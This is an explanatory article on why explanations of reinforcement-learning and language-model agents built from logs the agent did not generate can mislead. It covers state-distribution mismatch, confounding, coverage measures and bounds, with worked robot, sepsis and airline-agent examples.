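# Explaining an agent's behaviour from data it did not generate

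## Why the source of the data matters

An explanation of an AI agent's behaviour is an account, written for people, of what the agent does and what its choices depend on. Developers use these explanations to find faults, and auditors use them to judge whether an agent is fit for release. To produce one, an analyst examines the agent in a set of situations, often taken from a log of how an earlier version of the agent, a different agent, or people doing the same job behaved. The analyst can describe the agent correctly in every recorded situation and still mislead readers about its behaviour overall, because the agent in use meets different situations, or the same ones in different proportions.

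### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment. For a delivery robot, it might consist of a position, sensor readings and a battery level. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and results recorded in one run.

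A policy that runs for long enough visits some states often and others hardly ever. These frequencies make up its *state distribution*. To see where they come from, take the formula that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ is the probability of the starting state, $H$ is the length of the run, and $T$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s_{t+1}$ after action $a_t$. The policy appears in the product at every step, so a new policy acts differently in a given state and therefore reaches different states later.

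The *deployed policy* is the policy to be explained, which is in use or about to be released. The *logging policy* is whatever produced the recorded data, such as another agent, an earlier version of the same agent, a mixture of versions or a group of people. Data are *on-policy* if the deployed policy generated them and *off-policy* otherwise. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes off-policy data as "gathered by agents acting differently from the agent being explained". By that definition, even an agent's own training history is largely off-policy, because earlier versions with different policies generated most of it.

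### Why people use other agents' records

The most obvious reason to use data the agent did not generate is that an audit is most useful before release, when there are no records of the agent in use. Levine and colleagues point out that collecting new data is also expensive in robotics and education, and dangerous in driving and medicine. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient and would not allow a half-trained one, which leaves the treatment histories of past patients, in which physicians chose every action. New trials of a sales chatbot need live customers, whereas a company can simply record the conversations its human staff already have. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists much the same conditions for working from a fixed dataset (exploration that is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible) and warns that safety depends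 on what the dataset covers.

Both works are about learning a policy from old data. Explaining a policy from old data runs into the same constraints. It looks safer than it is because the policy already exists, and an analyst can usually give it a recorded state and see what it would do.

### What explanations of agents look like

Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. He counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a particular stretch of interaction.

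A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for its influence on the agent's choice. Analysts often compute these scores for every state in a set of episodes and plot them together, which turns many local findings into a general one. A *behaviour summary* is a small selection of clips. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, for instance, picks states where the choice of action is important according to the agent's value estimates, and adds what came just before and after. A *surrogate* is a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. Half of the 34 surrogate-policy works in the survey use decision trees. The simplest of all is a *rate*, such as how often a car brakes late.

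Other explanations account for a single decision. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a driving agent in the CARLA simulator and traced its choices to bad experiences in its training log. At one point, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead because going straight from that state had taken the car off the road in training episode 435. When the researchers replayed the log without that event, the agent's preference reversed.

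Saulières writes that the clips in behaviour summaries result from the agent's interaction with its environment "and thus reflect its behavior". This holds if the clips show the agent being explained, but not if they come from a log that agent didn't generate. Replacing the recorded actions with the explained agent's own actions only partly solves the problem.

### The policy and the situations

Nearly all of these explanations have two ingredients: the policy, and a distribution of situations over which someone describes it. For rates and averaged attributions the dependence is easy to write down. Let $g(\pi, s)$ be the finding about policy $\pi$ in the single state $s$, and let $d(s)$ be the weight that state receives. The overall explanation is then

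$$G(\pi, d) = \sum_s d(s)\, g(\pi, s)$$

The distribution is less visible in a surrogate, but it determines which states the simple model must get right. In a behaviour summary, it determines which clips are available. A log can supply the wrong $d$ even when $\pi$ is exactly right.

Suppose a robot comes to a junction where the logging policy turns left 90% of the time and the deployed policy turns left 20% of the time. The deployed policy's next choice depends only on an obstacle sensor in the left corridor and only on the battery level in the right corridor. An analyst who wants to know which inputs determine the deployed policy's choices has 1,000 logged passages through the junction and a copy of that policy. She queries it in each recorded corridor state, varying one input at a time to see which changes the choice.

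| | Left corridor (sensor governs) | Right corridor (battery governs) | Choices that the sensor governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 passages in the log | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 passages in deployment | 200 | 800 | 20% |

She concludes that the obstacle sensor governs 90% of these choices, but in deployment it governs only 20%. All 1,000 of her single-state findings were correct, and she queried the right policy throughout. A larger log from the same source would not have helped, since even a million passages would only have made the 90% estimate more precise. If the operator now spends the maintenance budget on obstacle sensors, none of it will go to the battery gauge, which decides 80% of the choices in deployment.

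The log overstates the left corridor's share by 70 percentage points. Because the sensor governs every choice in one corridor and none in the other, the summary is also off by 70 points. If the sensor had governed every choice in both corridors, the summary would have been correct for any log. A log with the wrong mix of situations therefore distorts the summary only when the finding differs between the situations that are over- or underrepresented.

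In a case this small, the analyst could also query the deployed policy at the junction, learn the 20%, and weight the log to match. Weighting would not help if the log contained no right turns. Real trajectories contain many junctions, and each one changes the mixture of states at the next.

### Signs of the problem in practice

On-policy data can also cover the wrong situations once the environment has changed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in which the policy stays the same. An agent moves through a grid of rooms towards a goal. In training it always starts in the top-left room, and a well-trained agent may take almost the same path every time. At test time it starts in the top-right room, which no training clip shows. The clips show the right agent, but they reveal almost nothing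 about what it does in the new room.

To address this, they used a second, exploratory policy to steer the agent into unfamiliar but reachable states, then handed control back and recorded what followed. In an online study, participants watched ten clips, either of this kind or of one of two more conventional kinds. They then picked the agent's true continuation from three candidates and, in a separate task, predicted whether it would succeed from a given state. The new clips raised scores on one of the two tasks. This modestly supports the idea that showing a wider range of situations helps people understand an agent better, but the exploratory policy was hand-coded for a simple grid world.

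The driving study has the same gap between the states it explains and the states the agent visits. Irfan and colleagues built failing variants of their agent by replaying the training log without the bad experiences, or without the penalties for them. Wherever a variant failed and the trained agent succeeded, they looked for a decision shortly before the failure where the trained agent would have acted differently, and explained that difference. They found such a decision in 140 cases, but the trained agent itself had passed through the explained state in only 38 of them. This choice of states is legitimate for their question, which was why the agent would take one action and not the one that led to failure. But the explanations together are a poor description of the agent's ordinary driving, because most of them concern states it never reached on those runs.

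Beechey and Şimşek measured how much error old data introduces, using a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough (53 states) for them to compute the exact answers. They trained a model to predict how the agent would act if some of its inputs were hidden, because such predictions are used to compute feature attributions. The model was most accurate when trained on data from the final policy. The error was larger when it was trained on records from the agent's own training. Importance weights, which make each logged item count for more or less so that the data matches the final policy, reduced this error but did not bring it down to the level achieved with the final policy's own data.

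### When one state is not enough to explain one state

With some methods, the source of the data matters for explaining a single decision as well as for summaries. It did not matter for the single decisions studied by the analyst at the junction, because whether a changed sensor reading changes the choice depends only on the policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a method for which it does matter. The method divides credit for an action among the inputs by Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Applying the rule requires specifying what the agent would do if it could not see some input. The paper defines this as the average of the agent's choices over all states that look the same in the remaining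 inputs, weighted by how often the agent's own policy visits each. The state distribution is therefore part of the definition, even for one decision in one state.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles; the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car obeys both and arrives, so each state accounts for half of its decisions. At the first sign, the car turns right with probability 1. When neither direction nor distance is visible, that probability is replaced by the average over the two states, which is 0.5. The two inputs share the difference of 0.5 equally because either is enough to identify the sign, so each receives 0.25. If the average is instead weighted by a log in which the first sign makes up 90% of the records, it rises to 0.9. The difference is then 0.1 and each input receives 0.05, a fifth of its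 earlier credit, although the policy and the state are the same. Beechey and colleagues criticise an earlier Shapley-based method for not specifying its distribution, which they expect to lead users to misread the scores.

### Faithful, plausible, and accurate about the log

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the deployed policy in the situations it covers. The term comes from work on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and contrast it with *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in their example, where a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

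Usefulness does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, but learn nothing true about how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human approval. Researchers agree less on what to use instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions.

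One common proxy is *fidelity*, the share of decisions on which a surrogate agrees with the original model. Fidelity also depends on the situations used to measure it. If a robot makes 90% of its logged decisions in the left corridor and the rest in the right one, but only 20% of its deployment decisions in the left, a surrogate that always agrees with the model in the left corridor and never in the right has a fidelity of 90% on the log and 20% in deployment.

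Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a discrepancy. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and in which regions of the input space. This is why the definition above mentions situations. "In the recorded corridor states, the sensor governs 90% of the deployed policy's choices" is faithful. "This robot steers mainly by its obstacle sensor" is based on the same 1,000 queries but is unfaithful, because readers would assume it describes the robot at work.

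*Accuracy about the log* is another, separate property. The statement "The robot turned left on 900 of 1,000 occasions" is accurate about the log, but it describes the old robot. No check against the records would show that it is wrong about the new one. Similarly, an engineer would accept the claim about the obstacle sensor, because engineers expect robots to steer by such sensors. Someone can find either error only by learning where the new robot goes.

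## Deciding what the explanation claims and what the log can support

Some explanations depend on where the new robot goes and others do not, so an analyst should begin by writing the intended explanation as a sentence, deciding what kind of claim it makes, and listing what someone would need to check it. The analyst should open the log only after that, to see how much of what is needed it contains. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also puts the purpose first, but it allows a broad initial question that the analyst narrows after reading some of the logs.

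### Four kinds of claim

For example, a policy might recommend treatment for hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which organs begin to fail. A claim about one situation might be that the policy recommends a high dose of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for a particular patient. Anyone who can run the policy on that patient's record can check this. A claim about overall use might be that the policy gives high doses to one patient in ten, or that it relies mostly on blood pressure. Checking either of these requires both the policy and its state distribution.

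A claim about results, such as that the policy's recommendations lower mortality, also depends on how patients respond to treatment, which querying the policy cannot reveal. Finally, a claim about training might be that the policy avoids high doses because patients in its training records who received them often died. Checking this requires the training data and procedure, ideally with the chance to change the data and retrain. Explanations that trace a decision to particular training trajectories are claims of this kind. Saulières describes an earlier classification of the field that groups these explanations with those based on parts of the decision problem, such as its rewards.

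An explanation of an agent's behaviour is easily mistaken for an explanation of its results. In the road-sign example of Beechey and colleagues, the first sign makes the car turn right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by an equally long route. The sign explains the turn but has no effect on the distance travelled. An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), makes the same point about feature scores. Shapley values computed on a policy explain its decisions but not its performance. Those computed on the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, explain only that estimate, not the behaviour or the performance.

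The table lists the four claims under two common levels of access. In the third column, the analyst has a copy of the deployed policy and a log from some other source. In the last column, an outside auditor has only a log.

| Claim | What it takes to check | Policy and an old log | Log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy does in this situation | Running the policy on the full input | Yes, if the log holds the full input | Only where the log shows the deployed policy itself acting |
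| What it does, or relies on, across its use | The policy and its state distribution | Only after correcting the mix of situations | Rates of action, if the log is a fair sample of the deployed policy's runs; no test of reliance |
| What its actions lead to | The environment's responses to those actions | Only where the log covers the same actions and no hidden cause distorts the results | Average results of the deployed policy's own runs; for another policy's runs, only with strong assumptions |
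| Why training made it so | The training data and procedure | No, unless the log is the training log and someone can repeat the training | No |

Feature scores for a single decision sometimes belong in the second row, since some scoring methods average over the policy's state distribution.

If another agent produced the auditor's log, the log contains no actions by the deployed policy. If the deployed policy produced it, the auditor can count actions but cannot vary one input while holding the others fixed. The auditor can therefore claim only that an action goes together with an input, not that the policy relies on that input. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, propose redaction and controlled access so that independent evaluators can read logs that companies will not publish. This would give auditors better logs but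 not access to the policy itself.

The evidence needed also depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a few verified incidents may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and that the main risk is missing some incidents. A claim about how a behaviour affects success needs stronger evidence, because missed cases and false alarms both bias the estimate. They advise against making causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

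### Who or what produced the log

With a classical agent, it may be enough to know which saved version of the policy was running. With a language-model agent, the same model can behave differently if given a different system prompt, set of tools or temperature setting (which controls how random its output is). Dubois and colleagues tell analysts to establish all of these, along with the *scaffold*, the software that runs the model in a loop and manages its tools and context. For chatbot conversations, they add whether users knew they were being recorded.

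Kirgis and colleagues point out that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can be hard, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider may each supply part of the input. In AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that this revealed to the model that it was being tested. An analyst who removes just those error messages and queries the deployed policy on the rest is testing it in a different situation from the one the agent faced.

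Ideally, a log should record each action and the probability with which the logging policy chose it. The correction that Beechey and Şimşek applied to old training data divides the explained policy's probability for a logged action by the probability under the earlier version that took it, so it requires both probabilities at every step. Developers who kept the earlier versions can recompute any missing probabilities. This isn't possible for human decisions, such as a doctor's, so the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from how often people chose each action in similar recorded situations. These estimates can be wrong if the log leaves out information those people had when they made their decisions.

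Mixing versions in one log causes a different error. Suppose version 1 of a customer-service agent always asks for confirmation before a refund and version 2 never does. In a log with equal numbers of runs from each, the agent appears to ask at random half the time, though neither version behaves that way. If every run carries a version label, the analyst can separate the two versions, but she should still check whether they served the same kinds of customers.

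### Which runs reached the analyst

Even a log of the deployed agent's own runs can mislead if someone chose which runs to keep. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, 100 of which lead to incident reports, and an auditor receives only those reports. In 80 of them, the agent had skipped a confirmation step. The auditor cannot tell from the reports whether incidents were more common when the agent skipped the step, because that depends on how often it did so across all 10,000 runs. If it skipped the step in 8,000 runs, 1% of runs led to an incident whether it skipped the step or not. If it skipped the step in only 800 runs, 10% of those led to an incident, compared with about 0.2% of the others.

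For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues want analysts to start by computing how common a behaviour is among successes and among failures. Analysts can't do this with incident reports alone, though the reports do prove that the agent sometimes skips confirmation.

Ordinary data cleaning can have a similar effect. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs among the usual preparation steps, though they say the decision depends on the goals of the analysis. In their example, they kept only runs marked as complete. If an agent tends to get stuck on hard tasks, dropping its unfinished runs makes it look more capable than it is. They also suggest reading a larger share of rare but important cases, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. This is a good way to find problems, but the rate of such cases in the sample will be too high unless the analyst corrects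 for the oversampling.

A test suite is also a selection of situations. Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers, only some of whom press for exceptions to company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about equally overall, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in on 13 tasks with insistent customers. An airline whose real customers are insistent would learn little about this difference from the overall scores.

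The recorded outcomes were unreliable as well. Half of the 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities, such as a reference answer that broke the airline's policy. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that a model would solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Many of the failures in the original logs were caused by faults in the test, so an explanation that attributed them to the agents would have been wrong.

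### When a hidden cause drives the logged actions

Some of the reasons doctors choose a treatment also affect whether the patient survives. In intensive care the reason is often how ill the patient is, as *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* (2015) explains, so treatment can be associated with death even when it does no harm. *Confounding* occurs when something related to both an action and a result makes the link between them misleading. When that something is the reason for treatment, epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*.

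Suppose a log covers 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Treatment lowers mortality in both groups. But across all patients, 33% of the treated died, compared with 18% of the untreated, because most of the treated patients were already severely ill before treatment.

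Suppose the deployed policy almost never treats anyone, and the analyst has to explain what its choices lead to. From the bottom row alone, she would report that the policy saves lives by avoiding a harmful treatment. If the log includes severity, she can compare patients who were equally ill, and would find that mortality would be 22.5% if everyone were treated and 30% if no one were. But if the doctors judged severity and didn't record it, she has only the bottom row, however many patients the log contains.

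The same error occurs with real records. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that policies learned from patient data were biased against aggressive treatment because mortality and the level of treatment were confounded. It could be correct to say that such a policy learned to avoid high doses because treated patients in its training data died more often, but the claim about results, that high doses kill patients, would be false.

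Confounding can also make a risk factor look protective. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that models predicting death from pneumonia can associate asthma with a lower risk, because patients with asthma are more likely to receive intensive care. "The model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk" accurately describes such a model, but concluding that asthma protects patients would be a mistake.

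Logs often omit the information an analyst needs. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that emergency patients may have no earlier record in the hospital's system, and that the other illnesses that complicate sepsis often go unrecorded. It computes worst-case bounds to account for these gaps. A guideline for reporting drug studies, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, warns that even electronic health records may omit the reason for a prescription or keep it in free text that researchers cannot access. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* recommends measuring disease severity where possible. Where it isn't, the paper recommends using proxies and testing how much the conclusion depends on the missing information.

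This problem does not affect claims about the policy's own choices if the analyst can query the policy, because she sets the inputs herself. An auditor who has only a log cannot do this. If a hospital moves its sickest patients to one ward and treats them more, treatment will correlate with the ward in the log, even if no doctor takes the ward into account.

### When the log holds more than the deployed policy will see

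Sometimes the log contains severity, but the deployed policy cannot use it. A laboratory result may arrive too late, or rules against discriminatory profiling may forbid the use of socioeconomic data. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study policies that make a sequence of decisions under this restriction. *Runtime confounders* are variables in the log that influenced the logged actions and results but are unavailable to the policy at run time.

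It seems natural to delete these variables so that the log matches what the policy will see. That turns a recorded cause into a hidden one. Kim and colleagues keep them and use this weight for a logged action:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t^X)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $h_t$ is everything in the log up to step $t$, $h_t^X$ is the part the deployed policy can see, and $\pi_b$ is the logging policy. Only the numerator is restricted to $h_t^X$, because the denominator describes why the doctors acted as they did, and they could see everything.

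If the deployed policy in the example above cannot see severity and treats everyone, the top of the fraction is 1 for every treated patient. The bottom is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones, so each severe case counts 1.25 times and each mild case 5 times. The 160 deaths among severe cases become 200 and the 5 among mild cases become 25, which makes 225 deaths per 1,000 patients, the correct 22.5%. If the analyst deletes severity, the bottom becomes 0.5 for everyone, the 165 deaths become 330, and the estimate returns to 33%. For several decisions in a row, the weights multiply.

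This works only if the log contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the later results, and if the doctors had at least a minimum probability of taking each action in every recorded history. The method handles variables that the policy cannot see only if they were recorded.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 20 visible and three withheld variables. As the withheld variables became more important, the standard method, which discards them, learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, the method's correction made little difference, even though they withheld a cognitive test score, four biomarkers and the disease subtype. Giving the policy the subtype as an input raised the value of its results by 6.05 on average, while each of the other five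 variables changed it by between −0.14 and 0.04. Deleting a variable from the log can therefore bias the estimate, and withholding it from the policy can separately remove information the policy could have used. An analyst explaining poor results should say which of these problems is present.

The restriction also means that the analyst cannot correctly describe a policy as responding to severity if severity is not one of its inputs, however closely its choices follow severity. The policy may be responding to heart rate, which rises in many severely ill patients.

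### What logs of language-model agents usually contain

Agent logs have gaps because of what developers built the logging software to capture, whereas hospital records have gaps because clinicians did not write things down. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. They found that existing systems commonly log the inputs and results of model and tool calls, running data such as timing and token use, and the context that links the steps of one run. The systems are less consistent about logging plans, stated reasons, exchanges between agents, and the permissions under which an agent acted.

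If a log doesn't record an agent's permissions, an analyst can't tell from the log whether an agent that never deleted a customer's file was cautious or had no right to delete files. If its successor has that right, the old log is no reason to expect the same restraint. A log may also lack the agent's reasoning, which software can fill in. Wang and colleagues describe a tool called Watson that reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, and they stress that the agent never produced this text. An analyst who quotes it as the agent's reason is using one explanation as evidence for another.

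Wang and colleagues compare logging systems on ten criteria, none of which concerns the probability of the chosen action. A developer who still has the old model, its exact inputs and its sampling settings may be able to recompute that probability, but an outside auditor usually cannot. They conclude that whether a log is adequate depends on the question, not on the log's size, and that later processing cannot faithfully recover what the software failed to capture.

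Public datasets are a poor substitute for a representative log. Many of them focus on failures because they are meant for diagnosis, and in some of these, researchers inserted the errors deliberately. They are useful for learning how agents fail, but not for estimating how often they fail.

Most methods in the survey that trace a failure to a particular step use only recorded runs. A few edit the suspected message or plan and rerun the rest of the task, sometimes holding the earlier steps fixed. Rerunning the task gives much better evidence that the step mattered, but it requires being able to rerun the system, and actions such as sending a payment may be unsafe to repeat.

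### Questions to answer before any computation

An analyst can continue without an answer to one of these questions, but will usually have to make a narrower claim. For example, if nobody knows how the runs were selected, the analyst can report what the agent did in those runs, but not how often it does so in general.

1. What exact sentence will readers see, and is it about one situation, overall use, results or training? A sentence that combines two of these needs separate evidence for each.
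2. Which policy does it describe, with which prompt, tools and settings, and in what period and setting of use?
3. Can the analyst run that policy on the complete recorded inputs, including error messages and earlier turns?
4. Who or what produced each run, and does every run have a version label?
5. Does the log give action probabilities? If not, can someone recompute them from a saved version, or must the analyst estimate them?
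6. Which runs are missing, and who decided to leave them out? A company that cannot share the missing runs may still be able to share their number.
7. What did the people or agents who made the logged decisions know that the log omits? The quickest way to find out may be to ask the doctors or operators.
8. Which logged variables will the deployed policy be unable to see?

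## Measuring the mismatch and finding the gaps

Once an analyst knows where a log came from, she can ask how its situations differ from those the deployed policy will encounter. If some situations appear too often or too rarely, and she can find out by how much, she can correct for this by giving each one more or less weight. She can't do this for situations that are missing from the log. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a survey of fields ranging from reinforcement learning to chemistry and climate science. Correcting for situations with few records makes the result noisier. If there are no records, researchers can only give a range for the result, unless they make assumptions about what they have not seen.

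At the robot's junction, 90% of the logged turns go left, but only 20% of the turns in deployment do. The obstacle sensor determines every choice in the left corridor and none in the right.

### How far off an average can be

The *total variation distance* measures how much two distributions differ. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for how often situation $s$ occurs under the deployed policy and $d_{\log}(s)$ for how often it occurs in the log. Then

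$$\mathrm{TV}(d_\pi, d_{\log}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \left| d_\pi(s) - d_{\log}(s) \right|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situation in common. At the junction it is half of $|0.2 - 0.9| + |0.8 - 0.1|$, or 0.7. Chen and colleagues also use one minus this distance, the *overlap coefficient*, which is 0.3 here.

Now let $g(s)$ be any finding that lies between 0 and $L$ in every situation, such as whether the sensor governs the choice. Its average over the log can differ from its average in deployment by at most $L$ times the distance:

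$$\left| \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,g(s) - \sum_s d_{\log}(s)\,g(s) \right| \le L \cdot \mathrm{TV}(d_\pi, d_{\log})$$

To see why, we can subtract $L/2$ from $g$ everywhere. Both averages fall by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. Now $g$ lies between $-L/2$ and $L/2$, so each situation adds at most $L/2$ times the difference in its two frequencies to the gap. Adding these up gives a bound of $L$ times the distance.

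At the junction $L$ is 1, so the bound is 0.7, which equals the error of $0.9 - 0.2$ in the analyst's summary. Most errors are smaller than the bound, because a finding is rarely at one extreme in the overrepresented situations and at the other extreme elsewhere. If the sensor governed 60% of choices on the left and 50% on the right, it would govern 59% of choices in the log and 52% in deployment, although the distance would still be 0.7.

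*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) applies a bound of this kind to audits of language models. Many audits score a fixed set of responses from a dataset, whereas a deployed model writes its own. Razeghi assumes that the prompts are the same in both cases and that a loss between 0 and $L_{\max}$ measures how bad each response is. Razeghi concludes that the average loss in the audit and in deployment can differ by at most $2L_{\max}$ times the total variation distance.

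This is true, but the bound is twice as large as it needs to be. The proof rescales the loss to lie between 0 and 1, then applies a result for functions with values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, which introduces the factor of 2. At the junction, Razeghi's version would allow an error of 1.4 in a share that cannot be wrong by more than 1. The factor of 2 is right for scores that can be negative or positive, such as many feature attributions.

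Even the tighter bound may be of little use for long texts. Two models rarely write exactly the same long answer, so the distance between their responses is often close to 1, and the bound then permits almost any error. If an auditor only wants to know how often a model refuses, she can sort the responses into refusals, clarifying questions and answers, and compare how often each occurs. The bound still holds because her finding depends only on the category. For the same reason, the analyst could compare two corridors and ignore the exact sensor readings in each.

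Mismatch affects explanations of whole runs more than explanations of single choices. Suppose the robot passes ten such junctions in a row, with the same probabilities each time. The deployed policy turns right at all ten in about 11% of its runs, while the logging policy does so in one run in ten billion. An analyst could still use this log to learn about individual right turns, but it would almost certainly contain no run with all ten.

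### What the log covers

Total variation distance does not separate thin records from missing ones. The *concentrability coefficient* does, because it compares frequencies by division. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\log}(s,a)}$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $d_{\log}(s,a)$ is how often that pair occurs in the log. A coefficient of 1 means a perfect match. If the deployed policy does something the log never contains, the coefficient is infinite. The log *covers* the policy if the coefficient is finite, and covers it well if the coefficient is small.

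The table compares three logs of the junction. In each case, the analyst has queried the deployed policy there and knows that it turns right 80% of the time.

| Turns in the log | Total variation distance | Concentrability coefficient | Share of deployed choices that the sensor governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 left, 100 right | 0.7 | 8 | 0.2 after correction |
| 999 left, 1 right | 0.799 | 800 | 0.2 after correction, but resting on one passage |
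| 1,000 left, 0 right | 0.8 | Infinite | Anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0 |

The distance is almost the same in the last two rows, although only the last log makes the answer impossible to determine. The middle log gives the correct answer only because all passages through the right corridor are alike. After correction, that log is equivalent to fewer than two passages by the deployed robot, as measured by effective sample size.

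The coefficient also helps with findings that are rare in the log. If no situation is more than eight times as common in deployment as in the log, no rate can be more than eight times as high in deployment. A surrogate that disagrees with the policy in 1% of logged situations would then disagree in at most 8% of deployed ones. The total variation bound alone would only limit this to 71%.

An analyst who has a copy of the policy and only wants to know what its choices depend on can compare states alone. She needs realistic states in which to query the policy, but the old agent's actions in those states do not matter.

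Researchers developed these measures to study how to learn good policies from old data. Their early results assumed that the data covered every policy the learner might consider. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) uses the board game Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy, to explain why this is unrealistic. Sampling all positions evenly would cover every policy, but the coefficient and the amount of data needed would then grow with the number of positions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage of a single policy, usually the best one, as a substantially weaker requirement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning a near-optimal policy.

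Explaining a policy requires data that cover that policy, but not others. A log that covers an expert does not help if the deployed agent behaves differently, even if a developer would call its coverage good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (Mao, 2023) gives a small example. An agent can reach a reward by going right once, or an equally good one by going left twice. The data cover only the starting state and the state to its right. A learned policy goes left and then right, and earns nothing. Its first move was as good as going right, and it made its mistake in a state missing from the data. An analyst who examined it only in the covered states would therefore report that it always chooses well.

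### When part of the behaviour is missing

Suppose the robot's log contains no right turns. The analyst knows that the deployed policy turns left 20% of the time and that the sensor governs all of its choices there. Let $x$ be the share of choices that the sensor governs in the right corridor. The share overall is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times x$$

She knows only that $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so the answer lies between 0.2 and 1.0. From the log alone she would estimate 1.0, but the true answer is 0.2.

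Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of a policy in the same way, into a part the log can identify and a part it cannot. Bounding the second part using only the lowest and highest possible outcomes gives what economists call Manski bounds. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) reaches the same limit for medical treatment plans. If doctors never started a plan for some kinds of patient, their records are consistent with any average outcome in the possible range for those patients under that plan. If doctors started the plan but always abandoned it later, the records narrow that range.

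To narrow the range without new data, the analyst has to assume something about the missing situations. One option is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar average outcomes. Khan and colleagues assume that the average outcome changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between two situations. The average outcome in an unlogged situation then differs from that in a nearby logged one by at most $K$ times the distance between them.

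They tested this on records of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the outcome was whether a visitor clicked on the featured article. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so every combination of visitor and article could occur. They discarded data to imitate a log in which some visitors never saw some articles, then tried to estimate the click rates of policies that would show them those articles. With $K$ set to 1, their ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. They also filled the gaps with predictions from a model fitted to the remaining data, which gave a single estimate for each policy, but these estimates were too high.

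$K$ is hard to choose. Logged data can show that a value is too small, if findings change faster than that value allows. In a second experiment, on a yeast dataset, larger samples ruled out values of 1 and 2. But the data cannot show that a value is large enough, because findings may change faster where nothing was recorded.

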